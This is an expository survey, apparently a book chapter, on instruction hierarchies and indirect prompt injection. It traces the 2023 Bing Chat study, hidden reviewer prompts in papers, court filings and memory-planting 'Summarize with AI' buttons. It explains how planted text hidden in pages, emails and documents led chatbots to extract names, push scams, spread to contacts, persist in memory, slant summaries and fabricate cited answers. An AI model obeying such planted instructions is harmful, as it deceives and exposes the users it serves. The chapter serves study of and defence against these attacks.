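OpenAI later separated its own rules from those of outside developers, which makes the order of priority system, developer, user, tool. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) define this ranking with sets of replies. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let *C*ᵢ be the set of replies that satisfy the instructions of the *i*-th role, counting from the top. If *B*ᵢ₋₁ and *C*ᵢ have any replies in common, then *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ. If they have none, then *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ and the model ignores that role's instructions.

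The developer's rule limits the hotel's chatbot to replies about travel. A user's request for five lines in Spanish narrows the allowed replies further. A guest's review demanding an essay on chemistry has no effect, because none of the remaining replies would satisfy it.

Ranking instructions by priority resolves conflicts between them, but many planted instructions do not openly conflict with anything the user said. For example, a user might ask for a five-line summary in Spanish of a review that contains a planted instruction to mention a particular booking site. The summary can satisfy both instructions, so the ranking rule, read literally, would allow the planted one. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) closes this gap by giving tool output no authority by default.

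Guo and colleagues also looked for a better way to train models to follow the ranking. A model may break a high-ranking rule simply because the task is too hard, so they chose very simple rules, such as including a certain word or keeping a number secret. A short program could check these rules, which avoided relying on a second model as judge, since it can make mistakes. The model being trained can also learn to score well by refusing everything, so they included harmless requests that looked forbidden and counted refusing them as a failure.

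During training, an attacking model wrote the lower-ranking messages. It had a limited number of tries against the current version of the model in training, saw which ones worked and revised its approach, so the attacks became harder as the defence improved. The researchers used this method on GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, with these results:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-ranking instruction upheld, average of 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
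| The same, against people who adapted their attacks | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| The same, for conflicts between system and developer | 86% | 86% |
| Unsafe behaviour with a safety policy in the system prompt | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Harmless requests handled correctly in a test based on the game Tensor Trust | 91% | 90% |
| Chat replies preferred to those of OpenAI's older o1 model | 71% | 66% |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

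Wrongful refusals hardly changed on the Tensor Trust test. They disappeared on the researchers' own test, where the score rose from 79% to 100%, but the training had included tasks of the same kind. The drawback was a drop in the quality of ordinary conversation, shown in the last two rows. The paper calls these slight regressions, while OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) lists the same figures under the heading "No capability regressions". Human attackers who adapted to the model still succeeded about 12% of the time.

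### The ranking in current models

OpenAI trains its models to follow the four-level order, although the retrained GPT-5-Mini was an internal experiment. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that models also learn the ranking partly from ordinary chat transcripts, even ones not designed to teach it, because the replies in them nearly always follow the system prompt. If the software puts the wrong role marker on a stranger's text, or an attacker forges one, this training leads the model to give that text too much influence.

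Models from different makers vary widely in whether they follow the system prompt or the user when the two conflict. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models with conflicting instructions on matters like formatting and vocabulary. Some favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and in others the position of an instruction made no difference. A developer who moves a chatbot from one model to another may therefore find that the same rule no longer holds. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, usually followed the user, but the researchers could tell from its internal activity which instruction it would follow. By altering that activity, they raised the rate at which it followed the system prompt from 13.2% to 53.0%, though they tried this on only four conflicts.

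Most of this training treats all broken rules as equally serious, whether they concern emoji or passwords. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a five-level ranking of instructions in which violations at the top count as more severe.

How well a model obeys its system prompt also doesn't reliably predict how it will treat instructions in a web page. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) tested conflicts between system and user instructions separately from those between user and tool instructions, and found that models which upheld the developer's rules well could still follow instructions injected through a tool. The hotel's chatbot might refuse to write a visitor's school essay but still follow instructions in a guest's review.

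## Instructions planted in pages and emails: the 2023 Bing Chat study

Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues named indirect prompt injection in *More than you've asked for*, released in February 2023. They pointed out that companies were connecting language models to search engines, email and other software, so a stranger's text could reach somebody else's chatbot. Earlier work on prompt injection had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing.

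According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), the attacker needs no access to the victim's chat, only the ability to place content where the model will look, such as a web page, an email or a database record. The attack also scales, since one planted hotel review could affect everyone who asks for a summary of the page. Largely for this reason, *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) calls indirect prompt injection the most consequential extension of the original attack.

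Something similar had already happened by accident. A user had published a critical post about Bing Chat, and when someone asked the chatbot to look him up, it read the post and was hostile to him from then on. This suggested that a stranger could change a chatbot's behaviour by publishing a page. Greshake and colleagues investigated what someone could do with this deliberately.

### From a mock-up to the real product

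The study had two stages, and the evidence from the second is stronger. Co-author Sahar Abdelnabi said in CyberWire's podcast interview *A dark side to LLMs* (2023) that the team ran the first experiments and wrote the paper in one week. Bing Chat was not yet available to them in Germany, so they built their own chat application using OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3, and LangChain, an open-source library for connecting models to tools.

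This mock-up had simulated tools for searching the web, viewing the page the user had open, fetching a URL, reading an address book and sending email. Each tool returned material the researchers had prepared, so no request reached an actual website or mailbox. They also set the model to always choose the most likely next token, which made the results easier to repeat.

The first results were mixed. When an injection told the model to find out the user's name and pass it on, the model often failed to ask, or asked and then did nothing with the answer. It also tended to stop pursuing the attacker's goal after a few exchanges, partly because the application discarded fetched text after each answer. An injection then stopped affecting the model unless something from it had entered the conversation.

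After releasing the paper, the team got access to Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4. Microsoft's Edge browser could show the chatbot in a sidebar and, with the user's permission, let it read the open page. The researchers wrote web pages containing injections, saved them on their own computers, opened them in Edge and talked to the chatbot in the sidebar. This let them attack a real product without altering a public page or exposing other users to the injections.

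By 1 March 2023 they had published a demonstration. Willison (2023) linked to it that day and wrote that letting chatbots read arbitrary text from untrusted sources was "a huge recipe for trouble". In May the team released a much longer version of the paper, with many more tests on Bing Chat and a new mock-up built on GPT-4. The paper appeared at a security workshop in November as *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023), the title most people know it by.

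The GPT-4 mock-up's system prompt told the model to avoid prompt injections, but the attacks still worked, much as Goodside's warning had failed to protect GPT-3. However, the application inserted fetched pages and emails under the system marker, the role that models were later trained to rank highest. The results therefore show that a written warning is a weak defence, but they are weaker evidence of how GPT-4 would have treated text with a more suitable label. The researchers' choice of label didn't affect the Bing Chat tests, because Microsoft had built that application.

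### How the attacker's text arrives

Greshake and colleagues described several ways to deliver the instructions. In what they called passive injection, the attacker puts them in a public place, such as a website, a social media post or a code repository, and a chatbot retrieves them while answering a question. The attacker may have to work to get the page retrieved, and Abdelnabi agreed with her interviewer that attackers could use the same techniques that already push malicious pages up the search rankings.

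Active injection delivers the text to the victim, for example in an email that a personal assistant or an automated spam filter will process. An attacker can also trick users into pasting the text into the chat themselves, which works even if the chatbot cannot search the web. The paper's first version includes a harmless simulation of this. The researchers gave ChatGPT a news article with an instruction in the middle to answer like a pirate, and it used a pirate accent for the rest of the conversation. (Pirate accents recur throughout the study because they do no harm and make it obvious that an injection has worked.)

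The attacker can hide the text on any of these routes. Vice's *Hackers Can Turn Bing’s AI Chatbot Into a Convincing Scammer, Researchers Say* describes a page where the planted instruction had a font size of zero, so visitors saw nothing unusual. The user did not have to ask about the page, because Bing Chat took in some of its content when the sidebar conversation began. Kai Greshake told Vice that the injection stayed active until the user both cleared the conversation and closed the page. He added that an attacker who did not control the website could put the text in a comment.

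A planted instruction can also be very short. In one test on the mock-up, a user asked about Albert Einstein and the model received a doctored copy of his Wikipedia article. A comment in the page's source, invisible in a browser, contained an instruction to run another search, which returned a second, longer set of instructions. The first instruction took up only 34 of the 1,865 tokens in the context window, or 1.8%, but the model still followed it. The second set could be as blatant as the attacker liked because the user would never see it.

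The researchers also encoded an attacker's instructions as a string of characters that a person could not read, and Bing Chat decoded and followed them. Instructions could also be hidden in images. The researchers had no access to a version of GPT-4 that accepted pictures, but they changed the answers of LLaVA, a smaller open model, with text inside an image.

### Six classes of harm

The May version sorts the attacks by what they do to the victim. The table also lists where the researchers tested each class, because an attack on a mock-up is weaker evidence than one on a product.

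| Class | Effect | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | The chatbot draws personal details out of the user | Bing Chat, mock-up |
| Fraud | The chatbot presents a scam as its own advice | Bing Chat |
| Malware | The chatbot spreads harmful links, or passes the injection on | Bing Chat for links, mock-up for email |
| Intrusion | The attacker keeps control of the chatbot, or influences a programmer's code | Mock-up, GitHub Copilot |
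| Manipulated content | The user gets false, slanted or incomplete answers | Bing Chat |
| Availability | The chatbot becomes slow or useless | Bing Chat |

### False and one-sided answers

To test whether Bing Chat could be made to give wrong summaries, the researchers adapted a known role-play jailbreak and put it in a web page. Bing Chat then gave answers that contradicted the sources it cited or were unrelated to them. The citations still looked normal, so a user would have had to open them to discover the problem.

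Another pair of injections described the user as a liberal from San Francisco or a conservative from Texas and told the chatbot to agree with that person's views. The researchers asked both versions how Donald Trump had handled COVID-19. One answer said critics had found his response ineffective, chaotic and misleading, while the other said he had handled the situation "very well and courageously". Each cited three news organisations, which for the favourable answer were CNN, the New York Times and CNBC.

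The team also told Bing Chat to hide information that came from the New York Times and to persuade anyone who asked that the newspaper was untrustworthy. When they requested a summary of American headlines, the chatbot included the newspaper among the links but left its reporting out of the summary. When they asked about the newspaper, the chatbot replied that the Times was known for misinformation and propaganda.

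When asked for evidence, Bing Chat summarised a Wikipedia article about controversies involving the newspaper and used the newspaper's published corrections as signs of a history of errors. In one session it also cited an article about Twitter removing the newspaper's "verified" badge, which had nothing to do with its accuracy. Most of this material was genuine, and a user who checked the links would have found real pages, but Bing Chat's selection of material and the conclusion it drew served the attacker.

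To avoid doing damage, the researchers tested an outright falsehood that almost anyone could check. They planted an instruction telling Bing Chat to hide the fact that Einstein had won a Nobel Prize, and the chatbot denied that he had. It also misreported an article from its search results, which it summarised correctly in a conversation without the injection. The researchers could not tell whether the planted text alone had caused the bad summary, because the chatbot's earlier denials were also in the context window and may have contributed.

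In a commercial example, the chatbot recommended one brand of camera over its competitors while presenting its advice as neutral. The researchers compared this with search engine optimisation, in which companies adjust their websites to rank higher, but thought it could be worse because users have no sign that the recommendation is an advertisement. They also thought attackers could use the same methods to defame real people, but chose not to demonstrate this.

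### Scams and harmful links

In the information-gathering test, the researchers planted instructions for Bing Chat to find out the user's real name without raising suspicion. The chatbot was then to offer a link that looked relevant to the conversation but contained the name in its address, so that clicking it would send the name to the attacker. The researchers suggested that a government could identify journalists or whistleblowers by planting such instructions on pages they were likely to read.

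In the cruder fraud test, Bing Chat told the user that he had won a $200 Amazon gift card and asked him to log in through a link to claim it. MIT Technology Review's *Three ways AI chatbots are a security disaster* (2023) describes another demonstration, in which the chatbot posed as a Microsoft employee selling discounted products and tried to get the user's credit card details. The user had only visited a page with hidden text while the chatbot was open.

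Two further tests involved links to malicious software. In one, Bing Chat warned the user to confirm their Microsoft account through a link or lose access to the service. In the other, it answered the question normally and added the attacker's link as further reading, after two legitimate search results. The second version is harder to notice because it contains no demand. A suspicious user might reject a sudden prize or a threat, but careful users are supposed to follow up sources. Abdelnabi advised people to check Bing Chat's links as well as its facts.

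### Memory, email and remote control

The researchers tested the attacks on memory and email only on their mock-up. They gave it a simple store for notes, and an injection in one conversation made the model save the attacker's instruction there. They then reset the chatbot, which behaved normally until the user asked it to recall the last conversation. It read the note and went back to talking like a pirate. A product that loads stored notes automatically would not need the user to ask.

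In the email test, the user asked the assistant to check for new messages, one of which contained instructions addressed to the assistant. The assistant followed them, looking up the user's three contacts and sending each a copy of the message. If the recipients had similar assistants, the message could spread from mailbox to mailbox like a computer worm. The published transcript covers only the first assistant, so it doesn't show whether the message would spread further. The assistant also told the user what it had done, which a real attacker would have tried to prevent.

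The remote-control test made the model check an attacker's web address for new instructions before each answer. The attacker could then change the chatbot's behaviour at any time by editing that page. The GPT-3 mock-up had trouble doing this consistently over several exchanges, but the GPT-4 version checked the address, retrieved a new instruction and applied it while summarising a page about birds.

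The second real product the researchers tested was GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. Copilot takes in snippets from other open files, and the researchers showed that text in one file could change its suggestions in another. An attacker might put such text in a popular software package and wait for programmers to download it. But the effect weakened considerably when the researchers placed the text inside larger programs.

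### Making the chatbot useless

Some attacks only aimed to stop Bing Chat from working. One gave it long tasks to complete in the background before each reply, and it often timed out without answering. Another used a special token that marks the end of a text, which often made the chatbot return a list of links with no answer. Instructions not to search the web also worked often, but not consistently.

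The most deceptive of these attacks made Bing Chat corrupt its own search queries in a way that a user watching the screen would hardly notice. The searches returned irrelevant pages, but Bing Chat sometimes made up an answer to the original question and cited those pages as its sources, so the answer looked researched. The researchers classed this as an availability attack because they had set out only to break the search.

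### What the attacks had in common

Bing Chat seemed to filter what users typed and what the chatbot replied. The researchers found that text the chat blocked when they typed it could get through when the chatbot read it from a page. The filter therefore hindered users who attacked their own chatbot but left them open to attacks by strangers through web pages. The researchers could not inspect Microsoft's system, but the filter probably did not check outside material.

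The attacker also often needed only to state a goal, and the model worked out how to reach it. The two political injections, for instance, did not mention Trump or the pandemic, but the chatbot applied the imagined user's views to both. A conventional malicious program has to specify what to do in each situation, whereas the model adapted the attack to whatever the user asked. Greshake and colleagues report that their prompts often worked on the first attempt, and they left the spelling mistakes in to show how little skill the attacks took.

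Finally, an injection could lead the model to take actions that reinforced the injection. After reading the instruction about the New York Times, Bing Chat searched for material against the newspaper, and the results entered its context window as apparent support for what it was already saying. The researchers expected this to become more dangerous as models gained autonomy, since an agent takes many such steps without a person checking them.

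More capable models were easier to attack, at least at that time. Abdelnabi told CyberWire that the attacks worked much better on the GPT-4 version of Bing Chat than on the GPT-3 mock-up. *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) tested a range of models later that year and also found the more capable ones more vulnerable. The pattern has not held consistently since. *INFUSE* (2026) found newer models sometimes more robust and sometimes less, and judged that attacks had compromised 19.6% of its test runs on average.

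### How far the evidence goes

The study gives no success rates. Its evidence consists of transcripts and screenshots, and its most precise description of how frequently an attack worked is "often". Greshake and colleagues explain that a rate would depend on what users ask, whether their questions trigger the injection, and whether the deception holds up over several exchanges. This is a fair reason for a first study to leave the measurement to others, but the demonstrations therefore show only that these attacks were possible. For a few attacks, the researchers also show an ordinary Bing Chat answer for comparison, which helps but does not rule out chance.

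Using local files kept the experiment safe but left part of the attack untested. The chatbot read the planted text because the researchers had already opened the page beside it. A real attacker would have to get the user to open the page or a search engine to retrieve it, and the relevant passage would then have to reach the model. The researchers chose not to test a search-based attack on Bing Chat because that would have required a public page.

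Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, added a line in white text to his public biography page asking Bing to include the word "cow" in its output. MIT Technology Review reports that an AI-generated biography of him later mentioned that he had won several awards "but unfortunately none for his work with cows". This was a single, harmless case on a page about a well-known person, but it provides some evidence that hidden instructions can work from the open web, without anyone giving the text to the chatbot by hand.

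The study also did not test whether anyone would fall for the attacks. The researchers acknowledge that Bing Chat was sometimes blatant when it asked for details or pushed a link, and that some of its false answers were hard to believe. Two later experiments suggest that people can be susceptible. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 people to chatbots with different system prompts. Chatbots instructed to extract personal details got significantly more of them than ordinary chatbots did. The most effective approach was to offer sympathy and share stories about other people, and participants saw little more risk in it than in a normal conversation.

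But Zhan and colleagues gave the malicious instructions directly to the model, so their result shows what can happen after an injection succeeds, not how often injections succeed. The other experiment concerns slanted answers. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) compared summaries that emphasised the benefits of something with others that emphasised its harms, and found that the summaries affected readers' views. About 20% of the participants were wrong about whether their results page had included an AI summary.

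The systems in the study have long since changed. Microsoft told Vice in March 2023 that the sidebar attack worked only in a preview version of Edge and that it was taking action to protect customers. By 15 June it had also fixed a related data leak from Bing Chat, according to Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*. The 2023 transcripts therefore don't show how a current chatbot would respond to the same pages.

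The researchers' claims about their results grew stronger over time. In *Compromising LLMs*, their slides for a security conference that August, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) wrote that all the attacks had worked as predicted on systems such as Bing, and that they had then informed OpenAI, Microsoft and Germany's federal office for information security. Abdelnabi had earlier said that "most" had worked, which fits the paper better because the email, memory and remote-control attacks ran only on the mock-up.

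The slides also state that "there can be no mitigation". The paper says only that a foolproof solution is hard to imagine. The reason it gives is that, as with jailbreaks, a filter built on a weaker model may miss a disguised instruction in retrieved text, while a model capable enough to decode the disguise may itself follow the instruction. That is a serious difficulty for such filters, but it does not prove that every defence must fail, and nor could successful attacks on two products and a mock-up.

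## Corrupted summaries

Greshake and colleagues showed in 2023 that text on a web page could make Bing Chat misreport what it had read. Similar text has since appeared in research papers, company websites and court filings, and researchers have begun to measure its effects.

A corrupted summary is one whose content a planted instruction has changed. A summary that is wrong because the model made a mistake doesn't count, however bad it is. Corruption takes five main forms, which the hotel page can illustrate:

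| Kind | Example in a summary of the hotel page | How a user could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Invented content | A heated pool that the page never mentions | Search the page for the claim |
| Omission | Nothing about the guests who complained of noise | Read all the reviews |
| Slanted judgement | "Guests love it", when the reviews are evenly split | Read all the reviews and weigh them |
| Undisclosed promotion | Advice to book through one particular website | Find the instruction that asked for it |
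| Unrelated text | A paragraph in praise of a brand of shoes | Read the summary |

Unrelated text in a summary is the easiest corruption to spot, so it is useful to researchers but of little use to scammers. Omissions are much harder to notice because every sentence in the summary can be true. A suspicious user can check a claim about a heated pool, but has nothing to check when the summary leaves out a complaint.

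### Why summarising is exposed

A chatbot could in principle answer a question about the cancellation policy from one paragraph of the hotel page. But to summarize the page, it has to take all of the text into account, so an attacker can put the instruction almost anywhere and expect the model to process it.

A summary has to stress some points over others, so an injected instruction to stress a hotel's good points need not conflict with the user's request. Training a model to rank its instructions therefore helps less against this kind of attack.

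Users want summaries so they can avoid reading the originals. Checking every summary against its source would catch many corrupted ones, but it would take longer than reading the source alone.

Scott Schlegel, a judge in Louisiana, warned in 2025 about the risk this poses to courts. Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026) quotes him explaining that an AI assistant reads "the full text layer rather than only what appears to the eye". One side in a lawsuit could therefore give the judge's software instructions that neither the judge nor the other side sees.

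### Telling corruption from ordinary error

A paired test separates the two. The tester summarises the same document several times with the planted text and several times without it, then compares the results. The model, its settings and the user's request must stay the same, and each summary needs a fresh conversation so that earlier answers can't influence later ones.

Suppose that several guests complain about noise in their reviews of the hotel, and that another review contains a hidden instruction to leave such complaints out. A tester makes 20 summaries of each version of the page. The figures here are invented:

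| Version of the page | Summaries that mention noise | Summaries that leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| Without the planted text | 17 | 3 |
| With the planted text | 4 | 16 |

The model leaves out the noise 15% of the time without the planted text, because a five-line summary can't include everything, and 80% of the time with it. If the text made no difference, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would occur by chance only about once in 11,000 such tests.

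The effect of the attack is the difference of 65 percentage points, not the full 80%, because about three of the 16 omissions would probably have happened anyway. A reader can't tell from an individual summary whether the attack caused its omission.

A single pair of summaries would be much less reliable. At these rates, the clean summary would mention the noise and the one made with the planted text would omit it in 68% of pairs (0.85 × 0.80), so a tester who tried only once would miss the effect about a third of the time. If the planted text did nothing, about 13% of pairs (0.85 × 0.15) would still look like a successful attack.

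If the output is a score, such as a rating out of ten, the tester compares averages instead of counts. A stricter test replaces the planted text with a harmless passage of the same length, in case any extra text would have changed the summary.

### Tests on ChatGPT

The Guardian tested ChatGPT's search function in December 2024, shortly after OpenAI had released it to paying customers. According to heise online's *Hidden hints on websites can poison ChatGPT Search*, the newspaper created a website that looked like a page of product reviews and asked ChatGPT about a camera reviewed there. ChatGPT's answers matched the fake reviews. When the page also contained a hidden instruction to rate the product only positively, ChatGPT did so even though the reviews were negative.

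Only the second result is an injection, while the first is ordinary misinformation. Heise online does not say how many times the newspaper repeated the test, but a model would be unlikely to turn bad reviews into a wholly good assessment by chance.

The security company Tenable (2025) described a related weakness. Its researchers set up a website that recognised the search bot and sent it a page containing an injection, while other visitors received an innocuous page. A user who opened the page to check a summary would find nothing wrong, even in its source code. Tenable first contacted the vendor on 23 December 2024, and no fix was in place when it published its advisory.

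In April 2025, Chang, Dai and colleagues reported three more demonstrations on ChatGPT in *Breaking the Prompt Wall (I)*. In one, they hid instructions on Chang's academic home page and asked ChatGPT, running OpenAI's o3-mini model with search on, for information about him. The answer included a paragraph praising "Xiangyu's Shoes", a brand that does not exist. When they asked in the same conversation whether these shoes were better than Nike's, its answer favoured the fictional brand and gave made-up reasons involving comfort, design and popularity.

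This result is fairly convincing, even though the researchers give no success rate and show no run without the injection for comparison. A model asked about a professor would almost never mention a non-existent shoe brand on its own.

The second demonstration is weaker. Chang and colleagues added instructions to the appendix of a research manuscript, uploaded it to ChatGPT and asked for an evaluation, as a conference reviewer might. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, gave the paper five stars and recommended a "Strong Accept". However, chatbots are generous reviewers, and without an evaluation of the unaltered manuscript there is no way to know how much of the praise was due to the injection.

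In the third, the researchers built a custom GPT that posed as a neutral adviser on footwear and wrote the preference for Xiangyu's Shoes into its system prompt. This deceives the user, but it arguably isn't prompt injection, because a chatbot's developer is entitled to write its system prompt. The researchers also describe a hypothetical attacker planting praise for a company in financial forums so that it appears in market summaries, but they did not test this.

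### Notes to AI reviewers

Before a journal or conference accepts a research paper, other scientists usually review it, typically by summarising it, listing its strengths and weaknesses and giving it a score. Some reviewers now use chatbots for part of this work. In July 2025, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found 17 papers containing messages to chatbots, written in white or extremely small text and meant to obtain favourable reviews, according to The Japan Times. The papers came from 14 universities in eight countries and were on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before or alongside formal publication. Smithsonian Magazine describes one, posted in December 2024, with a message in white text at the end of the abstract.

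These were real attempts to influence peer review, not experiments. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for similar wording and found 18 papers containing hidden notes. Ten notes demanded a positive review, three told the model to recommend acceptance, and two did both. The other three listed strengths to praise and trivial faults to mention, so that the review would still look balanced.

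Lin found no papers with hidden notes on four other preprint sites and regards 18 as a minimum. An author could hide a note in the version sent to a conference, where outsiders can't see it, and remove it before posting the paper publicly. The searches could find only notes that authors had left in the public version.

No one knows whether any of the 18 notes ever changed a real review. In *Publish to Perish*, Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) tested one of the notes on two papers that a major conference had rejected. They asked GPT-4o to review each paper and rate it from 1 to 10, five times with the note and five times without, using a separate conversation each time. The papers' average ratings were 8.3 and 8 without the note, and 8.7 and 8 with it. GPT-4o also still listed weaknesses, despite the note's instruction not to.

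Two papers and five runs are too few to rule out a small effect. But the model rated the rejected paper nearly as highly without the note, so the 8.7 alone is weak evidence that the note worked. The five stars in Chang and colleagues' demonstration may have a similar explanation.

Collu and colleagues then wrote stronger notes of their own and tried them on 26 rejected papers. The notes generally succeeded against GPT-4o. Against models from Google and Anthropic, they worked best when tailored to the model. Lin cites an earlier study in which planted text raised average scores from 5.34 to 7.99. In Lin's own tests, however, hidden notes had no effect when the reviewer explicitly asked for criticism. Whether an attack succeeds therefore depends on the note's wording, the model and the reviewer's request, and the attacker controls only the wording.

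In the largest comparison, *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had 12 models review 898 papers from two leading AI conferences, with and without a hidden instruction at the beginning. They hid the instruction with a font that showed human readers an ordinary phrase, such as a copyright notice, while software extracting the text got the instruction. They set the models to vary their output as little as possible so that the results would be repeatable.

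With the instruction, a substantial fraction of the papers that a model had previously scored below 8 out of 10 rose to 8 or above. The effect varied sharply between model families. The models' scores also differed a great deal before any attack. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, rated one conference's papers 2.43 points higher on average than human reviewers had, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rated another conference's papers about half a point lower than human reviewers had. A high score from one model is therefore much weaker evidence of tampering than the same score from another, so a fair test has to compare each model's scores with and without the instruction.

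### The trap defence

Some authors admitted that the notes were inappropriate. Others argued that many journals and conferences forbid reviewers to use AI, so a hidden note affects only reviewers who are breaking the rules and may help to expose them.

Lin rejects the claim that the notes were traps for reviewers who use AI, because they all benefited their authors. A trap would contain an instruction that reveals the use of AI without helping the paper, such as one to review a different paper. A glowing review doesn't reveal AI use, since human reviewers write them too. But Lin doesn't assume that every author meant to cheat. Several notes were nearly identical, which suggests that people copied them from one another, perhaps without much thought.

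An author who had hidden a note in a paper told the Blog of the APA (2025), a philosophy site, that a neutral instruction would have been better because it might not have put the paper at risk of rejection. But the author also saw a problem with obvious traps, since a reviewer who asks for a review and gets a recipe will realise what has happened, remove the note and try again.

In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) allowed some reviewers to use AI for limited purposes, while others agreed not to use it at all. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that, to detect violations, the organisers hid an instruction in every submitted paper telling any model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of any given pair was less than one in ten billion.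 The phrases looked ordinary enough for a careless reviewer to leave in.

The organisers found AI use in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use it. A person checked each of these reviews. Some of the reviewers had been required to review as a condition of submitting their own papers, and the conference rejected 497 papers as a result.

This is also some of the best evidence that hidden text changes what chatbots write in ordinary use. Chang and colleagues chose the documents and questions for their demonstrations, but these reviewers picked their own chatbots and wrote their own requests, and the planted phrases still appeared. The success rate is unknown because nobody knows how many reviewers used AI without being caught. In the organisers' own tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the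 time. Including two harmless phrases is a much smaller change than reversing a verdict, though, so the same models might be less likely to follow an instruction to praise a bad paper.

Another large machine-learning conference, NeurIPS, hid similar instructions in its papers later that year, and some reviewers objected. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, noticed one after converting a paper to a Word document. He assumed the authors had put it there to cheat and rejected the paper, but withdrew his objection after finding another hidden instruction in a second paper. Auer thinks other reviewers may have made the same mistake without discovering it, and says such traps damage trust by treating reviewers as suspects. The NeurIPS organisers say they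 have told reviewers who noticed the instructions not to penalise the papers.

Nihar Shah, who led the work at ICML, says researchers there gave it "overwhelming support". Lin's objection, at least, does not apply to the ICML trap, because the organisers had no stake in any paper and the phrases did not favour the authors. The trap also shows that authors who wanted to catch lazy reviewers could have done so without asking for praise.

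### Hidden text in court

A man representing himself in a Connecticut court gave a similar excuse in August 2026. The court had denied his request for a default judgment in his suit against a medical company. On 24 July he filed a new motion with instructions in white three-point type, telling any AI model that processed it to produce output agreeing with him and to help reverse the denial.

Harris Beach Murtha's *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026) describes how Judge Walter Spader noticed odd stretches of white space while reading the case on paper. The court ordered the man responsible to explain himself and warned him about concealed text. He then hid more messages, including a greeting and a link to a cartoon clip.

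He told the court that he was auditing its AI systems. In *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, Koebler (2026) also quotes him arguing that the instruction could do no harm, because nobody would discover the text if the court used no AI, and the audit would have achieved its purpose if it did. But an audit needs a recognisable signal, like ICML's two phrases. If the court had ruled in his favour, he could not have told whether the hidden text or his legal argument was responsible.

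Spader did not accept the explanation. He wrote that a filing must not carry "a second and hidden message engineered to change how the filing is reviewed". The man may continue his case but must file everything in person and on paper.

The court uses no AI to process documents, so the attempt could not have corrupted a summary there. The company's lawyers were a more plausible target. Harris Beach Murtha, a law firm, points out that lawyers now routinely run an opponent's documents through AI, and a planted instruction could slant the resulting summary without any sign of the cause.

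Brazilian courts have dealt with several such attempts. According to Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*, lawyers hid text in a filing to demand superficial legal scrutiny, but the court's AI flagged it and the lawyers were fined $16,000. In October, Maia (2026) reported in *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection* that Supreme Court justice Alexandre de Moraes had fined another lawyer 5,000 reais. That lawyer was defending someone accused over the riots of 8 January 2023.

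Somebody noticed the hidden text in all of these cases, so courts may be worse at detecting it than the cases suggest. Techdirt mentions that when lawyers tried hidden instructions on several AI models, some quickly flagged them but others did not.

### "Summarize with AI" buttons

The most commercial form of the attack puts the instruction in a button rather than hiding it in the document. Many websites now have buttons that offer to summarise the page with AI. Clicking one opens the visitor's own chatbot with a request already filled in, which the chatbot may carry out at once. In February 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported that some companies had added a second request that tells the chatbot to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

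Microsoft's researchers looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and legal services. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. The most aggressive prompts were designed to store entire advertisements in the chatbot's memory.

The summary the user asked for may be accurate, but the stored note corrupts a later answer, perhaps weeks afterwards, when the user asks for advice on a related subject. By then the user has probably forgotten the button, and comparing the answer with its sources won't show why the chatbot chose them.

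Such an instruction is also harder for a chatbot to identify as untrusted than one in a web page, because it arrives as the user's own message even though the user only pressed a button. A stranger's review arrives the same way when a user pastes it into the chat.

Microsoft's report shows that companies are trying to plant recommendations, but Microsoft counted attempts rather than successes, so the report does not show how many users have received biased advice as a result. Microsoft says the attempts' effectiveness varied between chatbots and over time. Its example of a finance director who commits millions to the wrong supplier is hypothetical.

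### Where search optimisation ends

The companies might not consider this an attack. Microsoft traced the buttons to ready-made tools that their makers advertise as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs". Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, points out that hiding white text on a white background was a search engine optimisation (SEO) trick 25 years ago. Microsoft compares the buttons to SEO poisoning, which manipulates search results, and to adware, software that forces advertisements on people.

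Some optimisation is legitimate. If the hotel puts its prices in a clear table and answers common questions in short paragraphs, both chatbots and people will probably summarise the page better. But a hidden instruction for the chatbot to rank the hotel above its competitors doesn't help human readers, and it is an injection under any of the usual definitions.

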